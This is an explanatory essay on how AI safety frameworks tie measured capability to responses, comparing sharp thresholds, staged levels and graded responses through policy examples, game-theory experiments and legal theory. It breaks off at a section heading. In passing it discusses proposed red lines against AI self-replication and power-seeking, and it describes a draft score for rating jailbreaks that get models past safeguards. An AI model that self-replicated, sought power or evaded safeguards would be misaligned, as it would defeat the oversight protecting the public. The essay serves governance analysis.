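# Sharp thresholds and graded responses in managing rising AI risk

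## How a trigger rule works

As AI systems grow more capable, some of their abilities become dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or taking over the research that produces the next AI system. Developers and governments have tried to prepare by deciding in advance what should happen and at what point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, known as a safety framework, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

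A trigger rule links a measured quantity to a required response, and it is set before anyone knows what the measurement will be. For example, a town might order an evacuation once the river gauge passes five metres. It could instead respond in steps, with sandbags at three metres, buses at four and evacuation at five, or add volunteers on the river bank with every centimetre the water rises. The same options exist for AI, and people who agree that the risk is serious disagree about which to use.

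### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has four parts. The indicator is the quantity someone measures, such as a test score, the computing power used in training, or the speed of progress. A line or curve converts each reading into an amount of response. The response may be a security measure, a restriction on who can use the model, or a halt to training. A person or body has to decide that the reading means what it seems to mean and that the response is due.

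OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four. Its indicators are scores on automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have a dangerous capability. The framework describes the capability in words. In biology, a model crosses one line if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The response at that line is tighter security, plus safeguards against misuse before release. At a higher line, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

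A score above the indicative threshold does not trigger anything by itself. The advisory group weighs it with other evidence and can ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial, before deciding. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves still more to judgement. It describes the dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has reached them, so the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The companies' rules therefore combine a formula with discretion, which can correct the formula's errors or add new ones.

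The response to a signal is also often more complicated than a single action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, describes two thresholds in sequence in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A model crosses the first when it has an ability that could enable extreme harm. Crossing it mostly places a burden of proof on the developer, who must then show that the model, with its new safeguards, meets a second standard before releasing it or training it further.

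### Three shapes

The reading, *x*, is a score on an imaginary index of dangerous capability, where 100 is the level of concern. *R(x)* is the share of the full response that the rule requires at that reading, from 0 (no response) to 1 (the full response).

A **sharp threshold** is a step:

*R(x)* = 0 if *x* is below 100, and 1 if *x* is 100 or more.

**Staged levels** form a staircase. With five lines, at 92, 96, 100, 104 and 108, each adding a fifth of the response:

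*R(x)* = (number of lines at or below *x*) ÷ 5.

A **graded response** is a ramp. If it starts at 90 and ends at 110:

*R(x)* = 0 below 90, (*x* − 90) ÷ 20 from 90 to 110, and 1 above 110.

A staircase with one stair is a step, and a staircase with a thousand stairs is practically a ramp. The designs therefore lie on one scale and differ in the largest change in the response that a tiny change in the reading can cause. When the reading rises from 99.9 to 100, the step takes the response from zero to full, the staircase adds a fifth of the full response, and the ramp adds half of one percent.

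A ramp also needs a response that can be adjusted by degrees. A developer could plausibly run more or less monitoring as readings change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is harder to adjust, since anyone who has downloaded them can keep them.

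### What noise does to each shape

No test measures capability exactly. Suppose scores follow a bell curve around the true level with a standard error of 4 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 4 points of that level.

Under the step rule, a model whose true level is 98 should face no response, but a reading of 100 or more triggers the full response. This happens when the reading is at least half a standard error too high, which is about 31% of the time. If danger actually begins at 100, each of these cases is a false alarm, meaning a response when the danger is absent. A model whose true level is 102 has the same 31% chance of a reading below 100, which produces a miss, meaning no response when the danger is present.

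Moving the line trades one error for the other. Lowering it to 96 cuts the chance of missing the model at 102 from 31% to 7%, but raises the chance of a false alarm for the model at 98 to 69%. Only better measurement reduces both errors here. With the line back at 100 and a standard error of 2 instead of 4, each chance falls to 16%.

Under the ramp, an exact reading of 98 calls for 40% of the full response. Noise typically shifts that figure by 20 percentage points, to 20% at a reading of 94 or 60% at a reading of 102. The response is almost never exactly right at this level, but it is seldom far wrong. The ramp calls for the full response only at a reading of 110 or more, which is at least three standard errors too high and occurs about once in 740 readings.

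Farther from the line, the comparison reverses. At a true level of 88, the step almost never errs, because a false alarm would again require a measurement error of three standard errors. The ramp begins at 90, only half a standard error away, so about 31% of the time it triggers a response when none is needed. These responses are small, averaging about 13% of the full amount.

| True level | Step | Staircase | Ramp |
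|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Should be 0. Wrong 0.1% of the time, by 100 points | Should be 0. Wrong 16% of the time, usually by 20 points | Should be 0. Wrong 31% of the time, by 13 points on average |
| 98 | Should be 0. Wrong 31% of the time, by 100 points | Should be 40%. Wrong 62% of the time, usually by 20 points | Should be 40%. Nearly always a little wrong, typically by 20 points |

The ramp is no more accurate than the step or the staircase, at least on one natural measure. This measure defines error as the gap between the response a rule requires on the noisy reading and the response it would require on an exact one. Averaged over all true levels from 80 to 120, with equal weight on each, the size of that gap is about 8 percentage points for all three rules. The averages match because a reading that is too high by some amount *e* has the same effect as shifting the whole curve sideways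 by *e*, and the area between a rising curve and its shifted copy is *e* times the total rise, whatever the curve's shape.

The shape of a rule therefore changes how errors are distributed but does not remove them. A step makes rare large errors, nearly all of them close to the line, while a ramp makes frequent small ones across a wider band. The ramp is better if one error of 100 points does more damage than ten errors of 10. The step may be better if every response, however small, causes a fixed amount of disruption, such as meetings, delay and some loss of trust in the alarm. Equal weighting also assumes that models are spread evenly along the scale. A step's total error is very small if most models are far below the line and large if many are just beside it.

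### What the AI lines measure

In the example, the reading and the danger shared one scale, but real indicators and the dangers they track do not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts indicators partly by how far removed they are from the harm to be prevented.

Compute thresholds are the least directly tied to danger. They set a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, which developers can estimate before they start. Both of the main laws use one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above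 that threshold must publish a safety framework if they also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Compute can be measured with very little noise, but it is only loosely linked to danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing power than people expected, while many large models have only harmless abilities. It recommends using compute only as a first filter. A fixed threshold may also go out of date.

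The two laws use it roughly that way. A single threshold determines which developers are covered, and those developers may then set several tiers of their own. METR quotes the provisions that apply to covered developers. SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and allows "multiple-tiered thresholds". The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

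A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thresholds usually describe what the model adds to what people could do without it, so the choice of comparison matters. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google compares against a world without generative AI. Some thresholds describe something other than help to a wrongdoer, such as an Anthropic threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research could plausibly explain.

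AI companies are using these thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the higher of its two levels, in cybersecurity. Google assessed a new model against its own levels in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). OpenAI also said in August that it would revise its framework, which dates from April 2025.

A threshold on expected harm, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its size, comes closest to what matters. For instance, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is an expected harm of ten deaths. The Frontier Model Forum uses the broader term "risk thresholds" for limits that state both likelihood and severity. It gives aviation as the model, where regulators cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can do this because they have long records of how aircraft fail.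 AI has no such record, and estimates of its risk rely heavily on expert opinion.

Google comes nearest to this approach among the three companies. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is reached when a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". But the framework doesn't quantify that harm, and Google tests for it by examining capabilities, so in practice this is a capability threshold. In general, the closer an indicator is to the danger itself, the worse the available measurements of it. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, but capability measurements are noisy enough that it matters whether the response is a single step or a gradual increase.

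### Where the designs part

Advocates of sharp, staged and graded rules disagree on five questions. The first is whether danger rises smoothly with capability or jumps at some level, in which case a single line could mark the jump. The second is how measurement error affects the people who have to respond to repeated alarms. The third is who gains from a reading just under the line, and whether they can get one without making the model safer. The fourth is how fast capability rises compared with the lead time, which is the time needed to put a response in place. The fifth is whether anyone acts when a reading is above the line.

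## The case for sharp thresholds

In the worked example, a sharp threshold was no more accurate than a ramp. The case for sharp thresholds rests mainly on how people behave. A company under commercial pressure, or a government that distrusts its rivals, may act on a threshold it set in advance even though it would find reasons not to act on a gradual rule.

### Deciding before the pressure comes

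METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is the early statement of this view. The organisation published it under its earlier name, ARC Evals, a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. METR proposed that each developer say in advance which capabilities its current protections could not handle, and test for them. If a model reached one of these capabilities before the protections had improved, the developer would pause further gains in capability.

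Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected a catastrophe and people who thought the worry premature could agree to the same policy. The first group would expect the tests to force a halt soon, while the second would expect them to find nothing, in which case the policy would require little beyond the testing. METR added that this would work only if the tests were accurate enough.

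Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, gave it a general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment names a capability and the safeguards a developer must have in place if a model has it. The developer accepts delay if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky's main example concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "tripwire" is a model that could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer of such a model could offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not do both should not even keep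 the model. Models without the capability would face no new restrictions.

A sharp threshold gives staff a deadline. If a company expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years, it can work out whom it must hire and what security it must build by then. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standard in time. A gradual rule also requires planning, but a team that falls slightly behind is only slightly out of compliance, and there is no single date when the missing work blocks a release.

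Sharp thresholds are also easier for outsiders to check, at least in principle. An auditor can check whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were in place. With a graded response, the auditor has to decide whether a company that made 40% of the full response should have made 55%. The advantage is smaller in practice, because it takes judgement to decide whether a model meets a threshold defined in words. Verifying that the safeguards are in place is probably easier.

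Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the company's commitment to pause scaling perhaps the most notable part of its policy, but the company has since retreated from that commitment. METR and Karnofsky had both allowed for exceptions from the start. Under METR's suggested clause, a developer could continue past its limit if it judged the risk from other developers' progress unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. A limit with such a clause doesn't prevent a company from going ahead, but it makes going ahead a distinct event that the company has to announce.

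Neither author expected voluntary promises to be enough. Karnofsky imagined formal industry standards within one or two years and regulation perhaps soon after. Part of that has happened, with California's SB 53. Karnofsky also wrote in 2024 that the best models seemed far from any proposed tripwire, but two years later OpenAI's Astra had reached one. Karnofsky is no longer an outside observer and now works on the design of Anthropic's scaling policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*.

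### One point for rivals to agree on

METR and Karnofsky wrote mainly about what a single developer could promise. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) instead asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

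A red line in this sense is a prohibition, the most extreme response a trigger rule can require. The organisers' examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, and building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. They describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. Governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI policy would all be harmed by an engineered pandemic. To agree on a graded rule, they would have to negotiate how strong the response should be at each level of danger, whereas a prohibition only requires them to agree on what to prohibit.

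Defining red lines is still hard. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its workshops in five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control, but these areas still have to be turned into specific red lines. A companion essay, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests that a ban on self-replication could have a clear technical definition. A ban on "power-seeking" is much harder to define, because an AI system may gather computing power or information for a harmless purpose that its user chose. A 2026 proposal for common thresholds among developers also depends on defining them.

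### Why a slope offers no place to stop

The theory behind drawing a single conspicuous line comes largely from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) asked why no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The weapons' destructiveness could not fully explain this, because by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. It was not obvious why using a small one against a submarine far out at sea would be so terrible.

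Schelling reports the answer that the first use of a nuclear weapon would remove the only obvious place to stop. If a small nuclear weapon is acceptable, so is a slightly larger one, and no limit on size stands out as one that each side can expect the other to respect, whereas a limit of none does. Strategists called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak, and they guarded it even against weapons that looked comparatively mild. Opponents of the neutron bomb, which would kill people with less damage to buildings, worried that this would tempt commanders to use it. Schelling had made the same point about poison gas in an earlier book, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. "No gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances.

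Suppose an AI company's rule adds a little more protection for each small rise in capability. A manager facing a deadline can say that releasing this model with last month's protections makes hardly any difference, and may be right. The same may be true of the next model and the one after that, until the protections are far behind. With a single sharp threshold, the first exception is a breach that colleagues and rivals can recognise.

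This seems right, but it fits some AI lines much better than others. Schelling's examples draw the line between none of something and some of it, as does a ban on AI control of nuclear launches. Most capability thresholds instead mark a point on a continuum, such as the point at which help to a novice becomes "meaningful". Someone can argue for moving such a line slightly, and then slightly again, which is the erosion the line was meant to prevent.

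Schelling also warned that even all-or-none limits can be undermined. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, regarded the nuclear taboo as a false distinction and wanted to end it. Time helped the taboo survive. When President Johnson declared in 1964 that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, he could point to 19 years without use. AI safety frameworks have a much shorter history, as the oldest dates from 2023. The nuclear record is also only one case, and Schelling allowed that luck might deserve some of the credit for it.

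### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

The evidence is better on whether a known threshold helps a group act together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran an experiment with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

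An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone in a group bought that share, each student went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought anything.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups reached it, and in each of the two failures one person had bought far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as all ten groups succeeded when the loss could fall anywhere from €10 to €20. In another ten groups, the students knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had paid. All ten of these groups failed, although they pledged about 158 chips on average, slightly more than the groups with a known threshold. They bought 77.

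The students' incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents the chip pays directly, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together, so each person does better by leaving the buying to others even though the group would gain from it. When the threshold is known, the last chip needed saves its buyer the whole €15.

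The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can stand. If the possible thresholds span a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip is worth buying when

15 ÷ *w* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means a range of no more than about 15.8 chips. To test this, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with 500 students in all.

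| Threshold | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155 chips, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. Widening the range by ten chips, to 140 to 160, was enough to end cooperation, and no group escaped.

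Later work supports the main finding but adds a limit. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played over ten rounds, so they could see whether others were paying. Ninety percent of groups reached a known threshold of $120, but only 30% raised that much when the threshold could be anything from zero to $240. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) describes a further experiment, with 750 people, that varied how much money groups needed to contribute. Every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64% did so when it required three quarters. A known threshold may not be enough when respecting it is very expensive, as a long pause in AI development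 would be.

In all of these experiments, the threshold represented one in nature. The players could not change it, and the loss followed automatically if they crossed it. A line that people draw has a known position, but crossing it has no penalty unless somebody imposes one. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the 2°C limit on global warming that governments endorsed in 2009. Everyone knew the limit, but the cuts that countries then pledged virtually guaranteed that they would exceed it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators had wanted the number to come from science because a political one would not be credible.

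Drawing the line cautiously doesn't help much either. The students who faced a range of 100 to 200 could have treated 200 as their threshold, which would have made them safe and earned the group the most money. Twenty-nine percent of them proposed this, but no group came close to 200. AI developers are arguably in a worse position, since they don't even know the odds that danger begins at a given level. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a related experiment, found that uncertainty was especially damaging when players didn't know the odds either.

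An artificial penalty might work if it is as predictable as the natural one. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Once the lost trade outweighs the gain from staying out, each country wants to join as long as it expects the others to. Bank regulators attempt something similar by imposing mandatory restrictions when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. For AI, the equivalent might be an agreed line, where any country or company that crosses it loses access to advanced chips or to foreign markets. The experiments are good evidence for sharp lines of that kind, but they offer much less support for a line backed only by a promise.

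### Is everything below the line safe?

The main objection to a sharp threshold is that it can lead people to treat everything below it as safe. If the threshold is a score of 100, a model that scores 99 is nearly as capable as one that scores 101, yet its developer can tell customers and regulators that it is under the threshold, and staff may become less careful. The design encourages this to some extent because it exempts models without the tripwire capability from costly safeguards, which Karnofsky counts as a benefit.

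The usual reply is to put the line well short of the danger. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest the dangerous capability is fairly near. The tests can be easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon, so a poor score is evidence that the model is some distance from the danger. The companion essay to the red lines call proposes that regulators define one boundary below which behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it is clearly not, and narrow the grey area between them case by case. Developers would then have to prove that their systems stay within the limits, so a lack of evidence against a system would not be enough to clear it.

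The buffer deals with the model at 99 reasonably well, because 99 is no longer close to the danger. But it causes more false alarms, and METR was worried in 2023 about tests that produce them constantly. It also can't guarantee safety, since Karnofsky accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Some harms build up from many small incidents and have no tripwire, and for those Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch and react than to commit in advance. The buffer does less about complacency, since people can still relax below an earlier line. A developer is free to take lesser precautions below the line, but a rule that required them would no longer be a single sharp threshold.

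## The case for graded responses

Supporters of graded responses would require lesser precautions at lower levels of danger, because most harm comes in degrees. They also argue that small measurement errors should have small consequences, and that a developer should always benefit from making its model a little safer, even when the model is far from any threshold.

In the worked example, the average error was the same for every shape of rule, so a graded response reduces the damage from mistakes only if large errors do disproportionate damage, which they often do. A developer that has to add protection will usually start with the cheapest and most useful measures, so the last tenth of the response costs more than the first tenth and prevents less. If damage grows with the square of the error, an error of 100 points is a hundred times as bad as an error of 10, and the step does about four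 and a half times as much damage as the ramp over the same range of models.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

Adam Kolber, an American legal scholar, made the general argument in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). He treats a law as a relation between an input, such as how carelessly someone drove, and an output, such as how much they must pay. The relation is smooth if gradual changes in the input produce gradual changes in the output, and bumpy if they sometimes have a dramatic effect and sometimes have none.

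Negligence law is bumpy, meaning that a small difference in conduct can make a large difference to the legal outcome. A driver who was slightly too careless may owe an injured pedestrian millions of dollars, while one who was slightly more careful owes nothing. Similarly, someone who used a little too much force in self-defence can spend years in prison, while someone who used a little less goes free. Kolber accepts that the law has to draw lines but denies that crossing them must have such large effects, because damages can be any amount and prison terms can be any length.

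Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, argues that bumpy laws fit badly with the leading theories used to justify punishment, which are smooth. People who think offenders should get what they deserve generally accept that blame comes in degrees, and people who want to deter crime have reason to make penalties rise with the harm. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, describes the same mismatch, in which a tiny change in harm or culpability can drastically change the punishment.

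The way scholars argue helps keep the law bumpier than it needs to be. Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, complains that they debate how to classify conduct without making clear what should follow from the classification. Two people may disagree about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter and still want the same sentence. Disputes about AI thresholds can go wrong in the same way. Experts who disagree about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help might agree about which safeguards it needs.

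Sharp thresholds can be smoothed in practice. Under an old American doctrine, an injured person who was even 1% to blame for an accident could recover nothing. Most states now reduce the award in proportion to the person's share of the blame, although many still cut it to zero once that share reaches around 50%.

Kolber doesn't want to smooth every law. Bumpy laws can be cheaper to run and easier to follow, and some laws are hard to smooth. A state could give 17-year-olds nine-tenths of a vote, but few people would think the gain in accuracy worth the trouble. Even then, Kolber thinks it helps to keep the underlying spectrum in mind. For AI, the argument depends on whether the response can be divided and whether the danger rises by degrees, which courts can usually take for granted.

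### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite came to graded responses by asking how regulators get companies to obey. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes an enforcement pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries persuasion. If the company still doesn't comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. The last two steps are suspending the company's licence and revoking it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

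Ayres and Braithwaite think smaller sanctions make a regulator more credible. A regulator that can only close a company down will hardly ever do so, because closing a large employer over a modest violation would be unfair and politically impossible, and companies know this. A regulator with many sanctions can use the mild ones, and the severe ones give companies a reason to settle early. This directly challenges the case for sharp thresholds, which relies on a large fixed consequence to make people act. Halting development at a company with billions of dollars in revenue looks like another sanction that regulators would hardly ever impose.

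The pyramid, however, responds to a company's conduct rather than to how dangerous its model is. A stubborn company could climb to the top even if its model were harmless, while an honest one with a very dangerous model would stay at the base. Regulators could therefore use the pyramid to enforce a rule that links safeguards to capability, but not to replace one. It also takes time, since each step gives the company another chance to comply. That delay is reasonable for a factory with a minor leak, but much less so for a developer about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. In that case, the regulator would have to start near the top.

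### Charges, insurance and liability

A charge on risk is the purest form of graded response. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and the developer pays that amount. A new safeguard would cut the chance to six in ten thousand and the charge to $6 million, so the developer gains by installing it if it costs less than $4 million a year. Under a sharp threshold of one in five hundred, the same developer already complies, so the threshold gives it no reason to install the safeguard. Economists make a similar case for bonuses that rise in a straight line with performance, because they leave no target to game.

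Someone has to estimate the chance of disaster, and insurers would do it if the law required developers to carry insurance. An insurer that charges too little loses money if a disaster happens, so it has a reason to inspect safeguards closely. But insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

Liability needs no official estimate of the risk, because the company pays for the harm that occurs and has to judge the risk itself. It works poorly for the largest harms, because a company with $20 billion in assets cannot pay for $200 billion of damage and so has a financial reason to prepare for only a tenth of the loss. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company caused a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable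 catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk while the company could still pay them. Courts would also need a standard to judge by. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, gives uncertainty about liability as one reason to agree on which safeguards each level of risk requires.

Charges have a further weakness if harm climbs steeply beyond some point. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a charge with a fixed limit when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. If compliance costs more than expected, companies will pay the charge and create more risk than the regulator intended. That excess is tolerable, and a charge is usually better, when each extra unit of risk does about the same damage as the last, but near a point where harm climbs steeply it could be disastrous, and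 a fixed limit is safer.

### Testing and access

Testing is easier to scale with risk than money is, because it doesn't require estimating the damage in dollars. A developer could run cheap tests on weak models and spend more on testing as scores rise. If the errors in separate tests are independent, running four times as many tests halves the standard error, so the added tests improve accuracy where a mistake would matter most.

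Developers can also restrict access to AI models by degrees. Anthropic screens requests to its Fable 5 model with classifiers, which are AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity work. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic can widen or narrow this "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic may allow, monitor or block a request. Each request still gets one of these three responses, but the share blocked can rise gradually as models become more capable. A wider margin also blocks more requests from legitimate users, including people trying to defend their own networks. Some proposals would take the same graded approach to the pace of AI development.

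### A severity score for jailbreaks

All of these schemes need a graded measurement. The AI industry has begun to develop one for jailbreaks, unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how broad their scope is and how easily someone could deploy them (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). The proposal follows the style of CVSS, the 0-to-10 score that security teams use for software flaws. Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had published its own draft scale that summer, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) also traces to CVSS.

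Anthropic's draft shows how such a score works. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks or targets does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools provide is assigned level 0, regardless of its other scores.

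Because ratings depend on what existing tools can do, a rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated level 0.

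The draft doesn't require a response at any level, so its ratings are indicators without trigger rules. A score of 4 doesn't oblige a developer to fix the jailbreak by a certain date, restrict the model or inform a government. Anthropic wants to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes company frameworks for whole models that do attach responses, through capability thresholds.

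People may well add cutoffs to the jailbreak score once decisions depend on it, as they did with CVSS. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. The payment card industry generally fails a company's external security scan if the scan finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher. The same graded score can thus support both tiered deadlines and a pass-or-fail test. The proposal for US federal rules also begins with a graded principle, "The more dangerous the AI, the stronger the safeguards", and then turns it into hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories.

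### Setting the slope

Critics worry that a graded rule leaves too much to the discretion of whoever applies it. The way developers handle jailbreak reports already shows the problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The developers listen to reports, but they dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

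Kolber separates the shape of a law from the amount of discretion it allows. A fine of $10 for every kilometre per hour above the speed limit is smooth and leaves the police almost no discretion, while "Drive reasonably or pay $500" is bumpy and leaves them a great deal. A graded rule can therefore be as mechanical as a threshold, but it takes more work to write. A threshold requires a choice of one line and one response. A graded rule requires decisions about where the response starts to rise, where it stops rising and what 40% of the full response consists of, and each decision is another opportunity for lobbying. Anthropic's draft usefully limits discretion by allowing assessors to raise a jailbreak's calculated level but not to lower it.

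Graded rules are also harder for outsiders to check. A published schedule helps, just as an income tax schedule lets an auditor calculate what someone earning $83,000 owes. It helps rivals and the public less, because they need to notice a breach without doing an audit.

The most worrying failure may be a slope that is set too low from the start. In the example of the charge, if the regulator gives in to industry pressure and puts the chance of disaster at half its true value, the safeguard saves the developer $2 million a year instead of $4 million. A developer that would have bought it for $3 million no longer does. The company still files its reports and pays its charge, so it looks well regulated. A similar mistake is easy to make with the jailbreak scale. If each level is five times as serious as the last, level 4 is 125 times as serious as level 1, but a response that grows by equal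 steps is only four times as large at level 4.

Carbon pricing suggests this concern is realistic. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2024* reported that less than 1% of global emissions faced a direct carbon price at or above the range experts recommended for keeping warming well below 2°C. Governments had accepted the principle of charging for harm, but then set the charge too low or exempted most emissions.

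Supporters of graded rules can answer that governments also set thresholds too high, and that a threshold nobody has reached changes very little. With a charge at half the right level, the developer would still have reason to buy any equally effective safeguard that costs less than $2 million. This answer is good for harms that shrink steadily as protection improves, but weaker where only the expensive safeguards work. For example, half the security needed to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights may not stop it at all.

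## The case for several levels with a margin before each

Security measures tend to come in packages, one for keeping a model's weights from ordinary criminals and a far larger one for keeping them from a foreign intelligence service. Such measures suit distinct levels better than a continuous scale, and most existing AI safety frameworks use levels. Supporters of staged levels want clear thresholds that outsiders can check, with each response small enough that a company will carry it out. A developer that has already tightened its security at a lower level also has a better idea of how long the next round will take.

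Many frameworks also place a warning somewhere below the line, so that work on the safeguards can begin before the model needs them.

### Levels and warnings in company policies

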